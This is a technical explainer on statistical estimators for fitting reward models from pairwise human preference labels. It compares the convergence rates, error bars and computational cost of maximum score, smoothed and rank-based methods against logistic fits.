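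This also explains why the Fisher information about b is exactly zero under the median restriction, which Chamberlain proved in *Asymptotic efficiency in semi-parametric models with censoring*. Fisher information is, up to a factor of 2, the log-likelihood ratio divided by θ² as θ shrinks to zero. Here that quotient is of order θ³/θ² = θ, which goes to zero. The lower bound on the variance is then infinite, so no regular estimator can have an error of order n^(−1/2). Maximum score still converges, but the labels provide too little information about very small tilts for the ordinary rate.

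Powell stresses that the slow rate comes from the assumption, not from a defect in Manski's method. He also reports a 1992 extension by Zheng, which shows that the information is still zero if the noise is symmetric around zero for every x. So developers who accept the argument about swapping errors, which gives them full symmetry, gain no information over those who assume only a majority.

The second population is unusual in that its probabilities jump slightly at the edge of the region where the odds reverse. Removing the jump changes the constants but not the power of θ. Changing the power requires assuming that the probabilities vary even more smoothly, as smoothed versions of maximum score do.

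### Why maximum score reaches this limit

In 1985 Manski and Thompson wrote that nobody had yet determined how fast the estimator converges. Kim and Pollard (1990) proved in *Cube Root Asymptotics* that the rate is n^(−1/3), a result that *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* also credits to Cavanagh (1987). The rate comes from comparing what a tilted direction loses on average with what it can gain by chance.

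Suppose the developers have 10,000 comparisons. A direction tilted by 0.1 predicts a different winner in about 184 of them, and those predictions are right 49% of the time instead of 51%, so it loses about 4 matches on average. In general, a tilt of θ loses an average of 0.041θ²n matches over n comparisons. The loss is quadratic in θ because a larger tilt changes more predictions, including some for comparisons where the majority is clearer.

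Each disputed comparison adds or subtracts one match almost at random, so the net change in matches has a standard deviation of about √(0.18θn). With 10,000 comparisons and θ = 0.1, this is about 14 matches, against an expected loss of 4, so the tilted direction will often win. It stops winning once the expected loss, 0.041θ²n, is clearly larger than √(0.18θn), which requires θ to exceed a multiple of n^(−1/3).

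The luck is smaller in logistic regression because a small tilt in b changes each comparison's contribution to the likelihood only slightly. The luck per comparison is of order θ/√n, and balancing it against a loss of order θ² gives θ of order n^(−1/2). In maximum score, the tilt either leaves a prediction unchanged or flips it, so the luck per comparison is of order √(θ/n), which is much larger than θ/√n when θ is small.

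Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, under the same assumption, no estimator can improve on maximum score's worst-case error by more than a logarithmic factor. Their result holds when the share of comparisons whose outcome probability is within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t, which is true in the example.

The exponent depends on how raters behave near a tie. If the majority's margin over one half grows like |v|^γ, the count of evidence above becomes nθ^(1+2γ) instead of nθ³, and the error is of order n^(−1/(1+2γ)). A smooth noise curve that is rising at zero has γ = 1, which gives the cube root. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tests its methods on maximum score with γ equal to 1/2, 1 and 2, where the expected rates are n^(−1/2), n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/5). So if raters stay unusually close to 50–50 near a tie (γ > 1), even more comparisons are needed than the cube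 root suggests.

At the opposite extreme, another of Manski and Thompson's designs makes the spread of the noise proportional to the size of the reward difference, so raters pick the better response 76% of the time, however small the difference. By the same count, the error would shrink like 1/n, faster than with any ordinary method. Human raters are unlikely to be this decisive about near-ties, but the case shows that how well maximum score performs depends entirely on how raters handle them.

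With d features and n comparisons, the error of maximum score is of order (d/n)^(1/3), instead of (d/n)^(1/2) with a known curve. If the constants were equal, maximum score would need 1/ε times as many comparisons to reach an error of ε. For a reward model with 4,000 features and 50,000 comparisons, the error with a known curve is of order √0.08, or 0.28, and maximum score would need about 177,000 comparisons to match it. This is only 3.5 times as many because both estimates are still poor at that error. The multiple becomes large when developers have enough data to estimate the weights well.

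Developers can need far fewer comparisons if they know that only a few features matter. When only s of the d features have nonzero weight, the best possible rate replaces d with s·log(d/s), a result from Mukherjee and colleagues that *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* (2019) reports. With 10 relevant features out of 4,000, this replaces 4,000 with about 60.

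### The price in comparisons

Liu and colleagues simulated the two-feature example 10,000 times at each sample size. With 250 comparisons, maximum score had a root mean squared error of 0.373 radians (about 21 degrees), against 0.202 for a logistic fit. With 1,000, the errors were 0.242 and 0.101. Quadrupling the data halved the logistic error but cut the maximum score error by only 35%, compared with the 37% expected under an exact cube-root law.

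Kim and Pollard's theory fits these numbers well. Working out the constant for this design gives an error of about 2.47n^(−1/3), which is 0.39 at n = 250 and 0.25 at n = 1,000. That makes it reasonable to extrapolate. Starting from the simulated error at 1,000 comparisons and applying the cube-root law gives the following costs:

| Comparisons used by the logistic fit | Its error in radians | Comparisons maximum score needs to match it | Multiple |
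|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.202 | 1,700 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 13,800 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 435,000 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 13.8 million | 138 |

The logistic errors in the last two rows are also extrapolations, based on the ordinary rate. Starting from the theoretical constant instead would raise the first two entries for maximum score to about 1,800 and 14,600. The multiple hardly depends on the distribution of the features. At 1,000 comparisons, it is 15 and 14 for the two heavier-tailed distributions in the same simulation.

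These multiples apply to developers who didn't need the protection, because the simulated noise was logistic and the logistic fit was therefore the correct model and had no bias. In this design, not knowing the curve's shape requires no extra comparisons to first order, so the whole multiple comes from allowing the noise to vary with x. A developer who is willing to assume the same curve for every x, whatever its shape, can avoid it.

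Liu and colleagues also fitted two other smooth formulas, a probit and a pseudo-Huber loss, which had even lower errors of 0.165 and 0.184 at n = 250. Both errors are below the efficiency bound of 0.204 for this design, so they don't indicate greater efficiency, and the logistic fit is the right benchmark.

An error of 0.242 radians matters less if the developers only want to predict which response most raters will prefer. A direction that is off by this much picks a different winner from the true b in about 4% of comparisons, but nearly all of these are close calls, so it matches only about 0.24 percentage points fewer labels than b does. The logistic fit, whose error is 0.101, matches about 0.04 points fewer. The error matters more when a language model is trained on the reward, because training favours responses that the reward overrates.

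### Error bars at the cube-root rate

Developers usually want to know how far off an estimate might be. For a logistic fit, the error follows a bell curve in large samples, and standard software reports its width. For maximum score, Kim and Pollard showed that the error times n^(1/3) behaves like the position of the highest point of a random path added to a downward-curving parabola. The path represents random variation in the match count, and the parabola represents the expected loss of matches.

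With two features, only the scale of this distribution is unknown, but with more features its shape is unknown too. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018) point out in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator* that the distribution depends on the raters' noise at the boundary where v = 0, which the developers declined to model.

The bootstrap is the usual method when an estimate's distribution is hard to work with. The developers draw n comparisons from their own data with replacement, estimate b again, and repeat this many times. They use the spread of the new estimates around the original one to approximate the spread of the original around the true value. Manski and Thompson tried this on maximum score in 1985, but Abrevaya and Huang showed twenty years later that the bootstrap is inconsistent for maximum score, so it can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

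Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020) explain in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* that the bootstrap fails because it reproduces the random path but not the parabola. The expected number of matches falls smoothly on either side of the true direction, but the bootstrap replaces this expectation with the original dataset's match count, which is a jagged step function. More data doesn't help, because the steps shrink only as fast as the region in which the estimate is likely to fall.

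Their repair puts the parabola back. For two features, each bootstrap round maximises

(match rate in the resample at θ) − (match rate in the original data at θ) − ½H(θ − θ̂)²,

where θ̂ is the original estimate and H is an estimate of how sharply the expected match rate curves at its peak. Subtracting the original match rate removes the jags and leaves only the luck of resampling. The last term supplies the smooth loss that the real problem has.

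In simulations with 1,000 observations and three kinds of noise, ordinary bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true weight 95% of the time did so only 63% to 65% of the time. The repaired intervals, tuned using only the data, contained it 94% to 96% of the time. For the first kind of noise, the ordinary intervals averaged 0.47 in length and the repaired ones 0.51, so being too short doesn't explain most of the ordinary intervals' failures. The true weight was 1, so even a valid interval ran from roughly 0.75 to 1.25.

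The repair requires an estimate of H, a curvature that can be estimated from a step function only by smoothing it. Computing error bars for maximum score therefore requires choosing how much to smooth, although the estimate itself has no tuning parameter. When H was estimated with a cruder, general-purpose method, coverage fell to 88% for two of the three kinds of noise.

Other methods have similar drawbacks. One method draws bootstrap samples much smaller than the dataset. In the same simulations, samples of 32 gave intervals that nearly always contained the truth but were 1.7 to 1.9 long. Samples of about 250 gave intervals less than half as long, which contained the truth 90% to 93% of the time. Patra and colleagues instead estimate smooth versions of the feature distribution and the choice probabilities, and generate new comparisons from those. This works with a few features, but smoothly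 estimating a distribution over thousands of features isn't feasible.

### Finding the best direction

The estimate is also hard to compute. Training a reward model relies on gradients, which show how to adjust the weights to improve the fit. The match count is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

With two features this doesn't matter. Each comparison flips at one particular angle, so a program can sort the angles and count the matches between each neighbouring pair of angles. Manski and Thompson generalized this by searching along one circle of directions at a time. With more than two features, their algorithm may stop at a direction that is the best on every circle it has tried but not the best overall, so they added rounds of random circles at the end. One round with 10,000 observations and 11 features took 54 seconds on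 a VAX minicomputer.

Maximum score is still hard to compute, even with faster computers. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, note that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Modern solvers can find an answer and prove it is exact, but published studies that use them typically stop at around 1,000 observations and a few parameters. Even with two features, maximum score needs nearly 14,000 comparisons to match a logistic fit to 1,000. For its high-dimensional experiments, *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* treats maximum score as infeasible and starts from a smoothed or a penalised logistic estimate. Its confidence sets remain valid whichever starting estimate developers use.

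Horowitz and Lee avoid the search when the features take only a few values, as they would if raters scored each response against a checklist. The labels then determine a range of possible weights instead of a single direction. Two linear programs, which computers solve quickly, find the lowest and highest reward difference that any weights in this range give a new pair. If both differences have the same sign, the method predicts a winner. Otherwise, it leaves the pair undecided or picks at random.

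## How much of that loss does smoothing recover?

Developers who rely only on which option the majority prefers can recover part of the loss by also assuming that choice probabilities change smoothly with the features. If all constants were equal, matching the accuracy of a logistic fit on 10,000 comparisons would take a million comparisons with maximum score, 100,000 with smoothing under a mild smoothness assumption, and about 32,000 under a strong one. With more comparisons, the smoothed estimate's error still never shrinks quite as fast as the logistic fit's, and the gain depends on a bandwidth that is hard to choose well.

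### Replacing the step with a slope

Maximum score counts a prediction as simply right or wrong, however close the call. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced this step with a smooth curve. The smoothed estimate is the b of fixed length that maximises

(1/n) Σ (2y − 1) · K(x'b / h),

where K climbs from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal curve, and h is the bandwidth. With a step in place of K, this sum would rank the candidates exactly as the match count does. With a smooth K, comparisons within about h of a tie count only in part.

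Smoothing reduces chance variation because a small tilt θ now changes about nh contributions by about θ/h each, instead of flipping some predictions outright. The chance variation per comparison is then of order θ/√(nh) rather than √(θ/n). The average loss from a tilt is still of order θ², and balancing the two gives an error of order 1/√(nh). If h could stay fixed as n grows, this would be the ordinary 1/√n rate.

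But a fixed h leaves a bias. In the running example of two normal features, suppose u, the feature difference at right angles to b, is a difference in length. Suppose also that raters recognise the better response more easily when it is longer, so that they pick the first response with probability F(v·exp(uv/2)), where F is the logistic curve. At v = 1, they choose correctly 80% of the time if the better response is longer by 0.7 and 67% of the time if it is shorter by 0.7. The majority is always right, so the median restriction holds, but among pairs with the same v, raters choose longer responses too often. A method that learns from these pairs will therefore put too much weight on length.

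The effect disappears at a tie and grows like v² away from it. With the cumulative normal curve as K, the large-sample formulas give a tilt of about h²/2 radians and a standard deviation of about √(6.9/(nh)). For 10,000 comparisons the best bandwidth is 0.23, where the bias is 0.027, the standard deviation 0.054 and the total error 0.061. Plain maximum score has an error of about 0.115 and would need about 67,000 comparisons to match that total. A logistic fit uses comparisons at every distance from the tie, so more data doesn't remove its tilt towards length.

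### The rate for a given smoothness

Suppose the choice probabilities have s bounded derivatives near the tie. At s = 1 their slope is limited, and at s = 2 the slope can't change abruptly either. If the density of the features is nearly as smooth and K is suitable, the bias is of order h^s. It matches the standard deviation, of order (nh)^(−1/2), when h is of order n^(−1/(2s+1)). The error is then of order

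n^(−s/(2s+1)).

The rate is n^(−2/5) for s = 2, which *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) gives for smoothing with the cumulative normal curve. *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* points out that smoothing doesn't improve the rate at s = 1, where it is n^(−1/3).

We can see why smoothness helps from the previous section's argument about two similar populations of raters. For the tilted direction to be the true one for the second population, that population must be split 50–50 wherever the tilted reward difference is zero. The first population's split there differs from 50–50 by an amount d of order θ, so the two populations' probabilities must differ by d. Without smoothness, this difference can be confined to a strip of width about d. If the probabilities have s bounded derivatives, the strip's width must be at least of order d^(1/s),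 because a bump of height d and width w has an s-th derivative of order d/w^s.

The evidence per comparison, measured as before, is then of order d^(1/s) · d². The total over n comparisons is of order n·d^(2+1/s), which reaches 1 when d is of order n^(−s/(2s+1)). For d = 0.01 and s = 2, the bump must be about 0.1 wide instead of 0.01, so roughly ten times as many comparisons provide evidence against the wrong direction.

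Horowitz (1993) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence of Parameter Estimators in the Binary Response Model* that, for any integer s ≥ 2, no estimator can have a faster worst-case (minimax) rate than this over the populations that the smoothed estimator's assumptions allow. A better algorithm can therefore improve the constant, but improving the rate requires a further assumption.

| Smoothness s | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth | Comparisons needed to match a logistic fit to 10,000, if constants were equal |
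|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same rate as maximum score) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times | 100,000 |
| 4 | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times | 178 times | 32,000 |
| 8 | n^(−8/17) | 4.4 times | 133 times | 18,000 |
| Ordinary rate | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 |

Increasing s from 1 to 2 provides most of the gain. Further increases add less and require assumptions that are harder to defend, because few people have intuitions about higher derivatives of a rater's choice probability, such as the fourth.

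### Why the gain may not appear

A curve K that rises steadily leaves a bias of order h² however smooth the probabilities are. To benefit from s = 4, K has to overshoot 1. The curve in Horowitz (1996), *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, climbs to about 1.05 at 0.58 bandwidths from the tie and then falls back to 1. Comparisons on the falling part get negative weight, which cancels the tilt from those closer in. The cancellation works only if the tilt grows with distance as regularly as the smoothness assumption requires. Horowitz's theory for the bootstrap requires a curve of order eight or higher, but the paper's main simulations use order four because higher orders are less stable and more sensitive to the bandwidth.

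The best bandwidth also depends on things the developers don't know. In the length example it was 0.23 for 10,000 comparisons. If length had no effect on the raters' accuracy, there would be no bias at any bandwidth in that example, and a much wider bandwidth would be better. The best bandwidth is much narrower when raters are decisive about even the smallest differences. *Asymptotic normality of a linear threshold estimator in fixed dimension* (2020) covers this case, where the choice probability jumps at the tie. Its theory uses bandwidths that shrink faster than n^(−1/2) but slower than 1/n. For 10,000 comparisons, n^(−1/2) is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001, whereas n^(−1/5), the order for s = 2, is 0.16.

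*Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator* deals with unknown smoothness by combining estimates from several bandwidths and curves. Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. But the main reason to use maximum score is that the noise may vary with the features, and Patra and colleagues report that the usual corrections are ineffective when it does, or when the noise has several peaks.

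Smoothing gives the objective a gradient, but it doesn't make the problem convex. Horowitz warns that the smoothed objective can have many local peaks. The 1996 simulations used a grid search over a single unknown weight, because experiments with more weights would have taken too long to run. *Local NLLS Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (Blevins and Khan, 2012) makes computation more convenient with a least-squares version that runs in standard packages such as Stata.

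### Error bars with and without a bandwidth

The smoothed estimate has a normal distribution in large samples, so textbook error bars apply in principle. But in Horowitz's simulations with 250 observations, tests based on that distribution rejected the true weight far too often, and halving the bandwidth from its theoretical best more than doubled the rate of false rejections at the 5% and 1% levels. The ordinary bootstrap, which fails for plain maximum score, brought false rejection rates close to their intended values for all three kinds of noise, including one in which observers are most accurate at a moderate difference and close to guessing at large ones.

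Rosen and Ura (2019), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, give a test that is valid for any number of comparisons and needs no bandwidth or smoothness assumption. If a candidate b is right, each label has at least a 50% chance of matching b's prediction. The test rejects b if, in some group of comparisons, the labels disagree with b more often than a threshold allows, where the threshold is set by simulating fair coin flips.

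It is also conservative. With 100 observations, two features and a true weight ratio of 1, a test at the 10% level rejected ratios between about 0.6 and 1.7 less than 10% of the time. That range covers about 14 degrees on either side of the true direction. The bootstrap test based on smoothed maximum score rejected ratios that were too high more often and, in most designs, rejected ratios that were too low less often. In two of the four designs, it also too often rejected some ratios that predict the same winner as the true ratio for every pair in the sample. The labels can't distinguish such ratios from the true one without the smoothness assumption.

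### A two-step version built for neural networks

Chen, Gao and Wen (2025), in *ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators*, smooth the labels instead of the step. They first use a flexible regression to estimate the majority's margin for each x, which is the probability that the first response wins, minus one half. They then choose the direction b that agrees best with these margins. A comparison contributes its full margin if b predicts the majority's side. If b predicts the other side, the contribution falls by |x'b|, down to a minimum of zero. A slightly wrong prediction therefore lowers the total only slightly, and gradient methods can fit b. The objective is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many neural networks also use, so the second step can be a layer on top of a network. The theory doesn't yet cover training both steps together.

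The estimator reaches the rate n^(−s/(2s+1)) only if s is larger than the number of features, because the first step estimates a function of all the features at once. In the simulations, with three features and logistic noise, increasing the observations from 1,000 to 5,000 cut the standard deviation of the first weight from 0.061 to 0.050, or 18%, when the first step used kernel regression. With a neural network, it fell from 0.084 to 0.051, or 39%. The cube-root law would give a drop of 42%, and the theory implies at least 50%. The paper lists only one set of tuning values, but the theory requires less smoothing as the data grow, which may explain the slow improvement.

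The information formula for a known curve gives a correct logistic fit a standard deviation of about 0.049 with 1,000 observations in this design, and 0.022 with 5,000. The two-step estimator therefore needed about 5,000 observations to match the precision of a correct logistic fit with 1,000.

### Many features

A condition like s > d is unrealistic for reward models with thousands of features. *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* instead adds a penalty to smoothed maximum score that pushes most weights to zero. If only k of the d features matter, the error is of order (k·log d / n)^(s/(2s+1)), which always shrinks more slowly than the ordinary rate. With 10 relevant features out of 4,000 and 50,000 comparisons, the error for s = 2 is about 0.08, leaving out constants, compared with 0.12 at the cube-root rate and 0.04 at the ordinary rate.

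The penalised problem is still not convex. Mukherjee and colleagues make it smaller by selecting features with a penalised form of AdaBoost, a standard classification method, then running smoothed maximum score on the selected features. All of this requires most features to be irrelevant, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of a language model's last layer.

### Would more close calls help?

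The variance of the smoothed estimate is inversely proportional to the density of comparisons at the tie. In the length example with 10,000 comparisons, only about 15% fall within one bandwidth of the tie. Doubling the number of comparisons near the tie therefore reduces the variance about as much as doubling the whole dataset.

Developers can collect close calls deliberately by fitting a rough b to a first batch of labels, generating many unrated pairs, and sending raters only those with a predicted reward difference near zero. In the running example, telling the true direction from one tilted by 0.1 took about 33,000 random comparisons under the median restriction alone. It would take about 4,300 if every pair had a reward difference between −0.2 and 0.2. About one random pair in eight meets this condition, and unrated pairs cost much less than labels.

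If developers keep narrowing the band as their estimate improves, the estimate converges at the ordinary rate n^(−1/2), without any smoothness beyond what the running example already has. This is because the true direction and a tilted one always rank a fixed share of the rated pairs differently, so the evidence per comparison is of order θ² instead of θ³. Horowitz's lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to random samples, where earlier labels don't affect which pair comes next. A learner who knows that the noise is logistic gains much less from nearly tied pairs, since a label at a tie carries only about 1.3 times the information of an average label in this example.

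The strategy relies on raters judging reliably where their task is hardest. If they guess whenever two responses are similar, extra close comparisons add almost no information. A slight preference for longer answers is more harmful, because between nearly equal responses it can determine which one most raters choose, and the median restriction then fails. Maximum score has this weakness with random pairs too, but a logistic fit to random pairs also uses comparisons where one response is clearly better and such a preference rarely changes the outcome.

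## Which estimators reach the ordinary rate without knowing the noise curve?

If every comparison has the same noise curve, several estimators reach the ordinary rate n^(−1/2) without being given the curve. Klein and Spady's estimator estimates the curve from the labels, and maximum rank correlation uses only the fact that the curve rises. A plain logistic fit also reaches this rate, even when its curve is wrong, if the features have a suitable distribution, such as a normal one. But if the noise varies with the features, all of these methods can converge to the wrong direction.

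### Fitting a rising curve along with the weights

*Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (Cosslett, 1983) estimates the weights and the noise curve together. For each candidate weight vector b, the method sorts the comparisons by x'b and finds the rising curve that makes the labels most likely. It then picks the b whose curve gives the highest likelihood.

Finding the best curve for a given direction b is easy. Wherever the sorted labels are out of order, the method replaces them with their average. If one direction puts six labels in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the likelihood is ¼. If another direction puts them in the order 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, four labels get probability ½ and the likelihood is 1/16, so the first direction fits better.

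This method has nothing to tune. Cosslett proved that its estimates of both the weights and the curve converge to the truth, but did not prove how fast. Groeneboom and Hendrickx report a proof that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), and in 2016 they still considered it open whether the rate reaches n^(−1/2). *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) proves the same n^(−1/3) rate for a version that minimises squared errors.

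The likelihood is nearly flat around its peak. A tilt of θ lowers the average log-likelihood by an amount of order θ², so locating the peak to within n^(−1/2) requires knowing its height to within about 1/n. Fitting the noise curve seems to add a larger error, of order n^(−2/3). With 10,000 comparisons, n^(−2/3) is about 0.002, while 1/n is 0.0001. The usual proof therefore guarantees only the cube-root rate.

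Groeneboom and Hendrickx avoid the problem by using the same fitted curves to find the b at which the prediction errors, y minus the fitted probability, are uncorrelated with the features. This correlation changes in proportion to θ, not θ², so they need to know it only to within n^(−1/2), and an extra error of order n^(−2/3) does no harm. They proved that this estimator reaches the ordinary rate without smoothing. It isn't efficient, and getting close to the efficiency bound requires estimating the curve's slope, which does need smoothing. *Simple Semiparametric Estimation of Ordered Response Models* extends the tuning-free method to answers on an ordered scale, such as "slightly better" and "much better".

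### Plugging in a smoothed curve

Klein and Spady replace the rising step function with a local average. For each candidate b, they estimate the probability that the first response wins a comparison by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar values of x'b. They put these probabilities into the ordinary log-likelihood and choose the b that maximises it. The local average approximates the noise curve when b is correct, and a curve that predicts the labels less well when b is wrong.

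This estimator reaches the efficiency bound because small errors in the estimated curve have no first-order effect on the weights. However, developers have to choose a bandwidth and a trimming rule.

Cosslett derived essentially the same estimator in 2005 by smoothing the likelihood before maximising it over all curves. This derivation allows ordinary smoothing weights, whereas Klein and Spady used special ones that reduce bias. The bandwidth can shrink at any rate between n^(−1/5) and n^(−1/8). Trimming can also introduce bias, which Cosslett avoids by giving both terms of the likelihood the same trimming factor.

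De Luca (2008) wrote Stata commands for Klein and Spady's method, and *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund, 2025) proposed a simpler version.

### Ranking comparisons against each other

Han's maximum rank correlation estimator, introduced in 1987, works without estimating the noise curve. Across every two comparisons with different labels, it chooses the b that most often gives the comparison labelled 1 the higher x'b. This is equivalent to maximising the area under the ROC curve.

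Suppose raters pick the first response 80% of the time in one comparison and 60% of the time in another. The chance that only the 80% comparison gets a 1 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the chance that only the 60% comparison gets a 1 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. So a direction scores higher on average if it ranks the 80% comparison above the other, which the true b always does if the curve rises.

Maximum score is the special case of maximum rank correlation in which each comparison is matched only with its own reversal, the same two responses in the opposite order with the opposite label. Matching different comparisons with each other requires them to share a noise curve, but it improves the rate. Sherman (1993), in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, proved that the estimator's error is of order n^(−1/2) and normally distributed in large samples.

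The lecture handout *Moment Maximal Inequalities for U-processes and Asymptotic Normality of Maximum Rank Correlation* goes through the proof. As b tilts, the ranking of any two comparisons flips abruptly, as predictions do in maximum score. But each comparison is ranked against n − 1 others, and these rankings flip at different tilts, so the average over all possible partners changes smoothly. Sherman splits the count into these smooth averages, one for each comparison, and a negligible remainder. The chance variation from a tilt θ is then of order θ/√n, as in logistic regression, which gives the ordinary rate.

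Sherman also found that the estimator misses the efficiency bound for binary choice. It does so because the derivative of the smooth averages, which otherwise matches the efficient score, weights each comparison in proportion to how many other comparisons have a similar reward difference. With logistic noise, the efficient weight is the same for every comparison. As a result, rank correlation needs about 8% more comparisons than an efficient estimator in the running example of two normal features and logistic noise.

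That is a small drawback given that there is no bandwidth to choose. Computation is the harder problem because the count is still a step function with no useful gradient. Kallus adapts the joint fit, the plug-in likelihood and ranking to language model training.

| Method, assuming a common curve | What developers must choose | Proven rate | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fit of weights and a rising curve | Nothing | At least n^(−1/3) | Unknown |
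| Uncorrelated errors with a rising curve | A cut-off for extreme probabilities | n^(−1/2) | No |
| Plug-in likelihood | A bandwidth and a trimming rule | n^(−1/2) | Yes |
| Maximum rank correlation | Nothing | n^(−1/2) | No |

### Keeping the wrong curve

Developers may not need any of these methods. In *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecification* (1983), Ruud gave conditions under which a choice model with the wrong noise distribution still finds the right relative weights, but he conceded they were too restrictive to apply generally. Li and Duan proved a broader result in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989). The true curve can have any shape, as long as the outcome depends on the features only through v. The fit can use any convex loss whose average has a proper minimum, such as the logistic loss. E[x|v] must be linear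 in v.

Elliptical distributions, whose density is constant along ellipses with the same centre and shape, satisfy the last condition. They include the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed multivariate t and Laplace distributions. For normal features, *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) shows that even a straight-line fit recovers the direction if the curve is correlated with v. This is always true in comparisons, because the better response wins more than half the time.

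Liu and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in April 2026 as a way around the slow rate of maximum score. They replace the count of correct predictions with a smooth score φ, so that a comparison contributes φ(x'b) if the first response won and φ(−x'b) if the second did. Their main conditions are:

- φ is strictly concave and increasing, as with logistic, probit and pseudo-Huber losses, but not the hinge loss.
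- The chance that the first response wins depends only on v, and is above one half when v is positive and below it when v is negative.
- E[x|v] is linear in v.
- The features vary enough that any two different directions disagree about some pairs.

The best b under the smooth score is then unique and points in the true direction.

The proof compares an arbitrary set of weights c with a multiple of the true weights b. Because E[x|v] is linear, we can write

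x'c = a·v + W,

where a is the same number for every comparison and W averages zero at every v. W can't help to predict the label, since only v affects the choice. It does make the predictions vary among comparisons that have the same chance of either outcome, and Jensen's inequality implies that this variation lowers the average of a concave score.

For example, suppose the true curve is logistic and v = 1, so the first response wins 73% of the time. With a = 1 and W = 0, the logistic fit predicts 73% every time, and its average loss is 0.58. If W is 1 in half of these comparisons and −1 in the other half, the fit predicts 88% and 50% respectively, and the average loss rises to 0.68. Removing W always improves the fit, so the best weights are a multiple of b, and the multiple is positive because the better response usually wins.

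Most of this argument follows from Li and Duan's theorem, which Liu and colleagues don't cite. They add the connection to maximum score and show that ordinary error bars and the ordinary bootstrap work. In their simulations with normal features, 95% intervals from the logistic fit contained the true direction 92% of the time with 250 comparisons and 94.5% of the time with 1,000. The simulated noise was logistic, so these simulations don't test how the intervals perform when the logistic curve is wrong.

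An estimator that keeps the wrong curve can need very few extra comparisons. If raters in the running example answer 10% of comparisons at random, a logistic fit that ignores this would need only about 1% more comparisons than an efficient estimator. Li and Duan also showed that when the features are elliptical, the usual tests of hypotheses about the direction, such as whether two weights are equal, need only a single rescaling.

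### Why this doesn't contradict the cube-root limit

The earlier argument for the cube-root limit used a second population of raters, whose majority agrees with a slightly tilted direction. Assuming a common noise curve rules out that population.

Klein and Spady's estimator reaches n^(−1/2) without requiring E[x|v] to be linear, so the common noise curve improves the rate. When E[x|v] is linear, developers can keep the wrong curve instead of estimating the right one.

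If the second population did exist, a logistic fit would miss most of the difference. For a tilt of 0.1 radians, the fit would move only about 0.005 radians towards the new direction. An error of about 0.095 radians would remain however many comparisons the developers collected.

### When features take only a few values

Suppose that raters value only how many sources a response cites and whether its answer is correct, and that a correct answer is worth five sources, so b = (1, 5). In 80% of pairs, the responses differ only by one source. In another 10% they differ only by five sources, and in the last 10% they differ only in correctness. Raters follow a logistic curve but answer 10% of comparisons at random. They pick the better response 71% of the time when it has one more source, and 94% of the time when it has five more or is the only correct one.

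With unlimited data, a logistic fit gives each source a weight of 0.78 and a correct answer a weight of 2.82, so a correct answer counts as much as 3.6 sources. The reward model therefore scores a wrong answer with four extra sources higher than a correct one, although 71% of raters would pick the correct one.

The fit is wrong because E[x|v] isn't linear. At v = 1, the responses never differ in correctness, but at v = 5 they do in half of the comparisons. Because the responses differ in correctness only where random answers have flattened the true curve, the flattening lowers the logistic fit's estimate of the value of correctness.

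Robust standard errors don't solve this problem. *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) sees little justification for them in choice models, because the estimate itself usually converges to the wrong value when the model is wrong. With enough data, a correct error bar around 3.6 still wouldn't include 5.

Learning the curve doesn't fully help here either. Five sources win as often as a correct answer, so a developer who knows that the curve never flattens can conclude they are worth the same. But Cosslett's joint fit allows flat stretches in the curve, so any weight above one source fits the labels equally well. Rank correlation doesn't distinguish these weights either. Its consistency proof assumes continuous features, which would provide comparisons at intermediate values of v.

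### When noise depends on the prompt

Noise that varies between prompts isn't always a problem. Suppose half of the prompts have twice the noise scale of the rest, so that a reward difference that gives 90% correct picks on the less noisy prompts gives 75% on the noisier ones. If the feature differences have the same distribution on both kinds of prompt, raters are right 82.5% of the time at that reward difference, whatever the features are. The two curves average into a common one, so the methods above still work.

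These estimators fail when the noise is related to the features. Suppose a unit of correctness and a unit of tone are equally valuable, so b = (1, 1). The two responses nearly always differ only in correctness on coding prompts and only in tone on advice prompts, where the noise scale is twice as large. A logistic fit then gives tone about half the weight of correctness, because the labels about tone are noisier.

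The joint fit, the plug-in likelihood and rank correlation all wrongly halve the weight on tone. With that weight, a single curve fits nearly all the comparisons perfectly, so comparing predicted with actual choice rates would hardly reveal the error. The error shows up in the rare pairs where correctness and tone conflict. If one response is better by 1 in correctness and the other by 1.5 in tone, most raters prefer the one with the better tone, but the fitted reward ranks it lower. Maximum score would eventually get the weights right from such pairs, but it would need a great many comparisons to collect enough of them.

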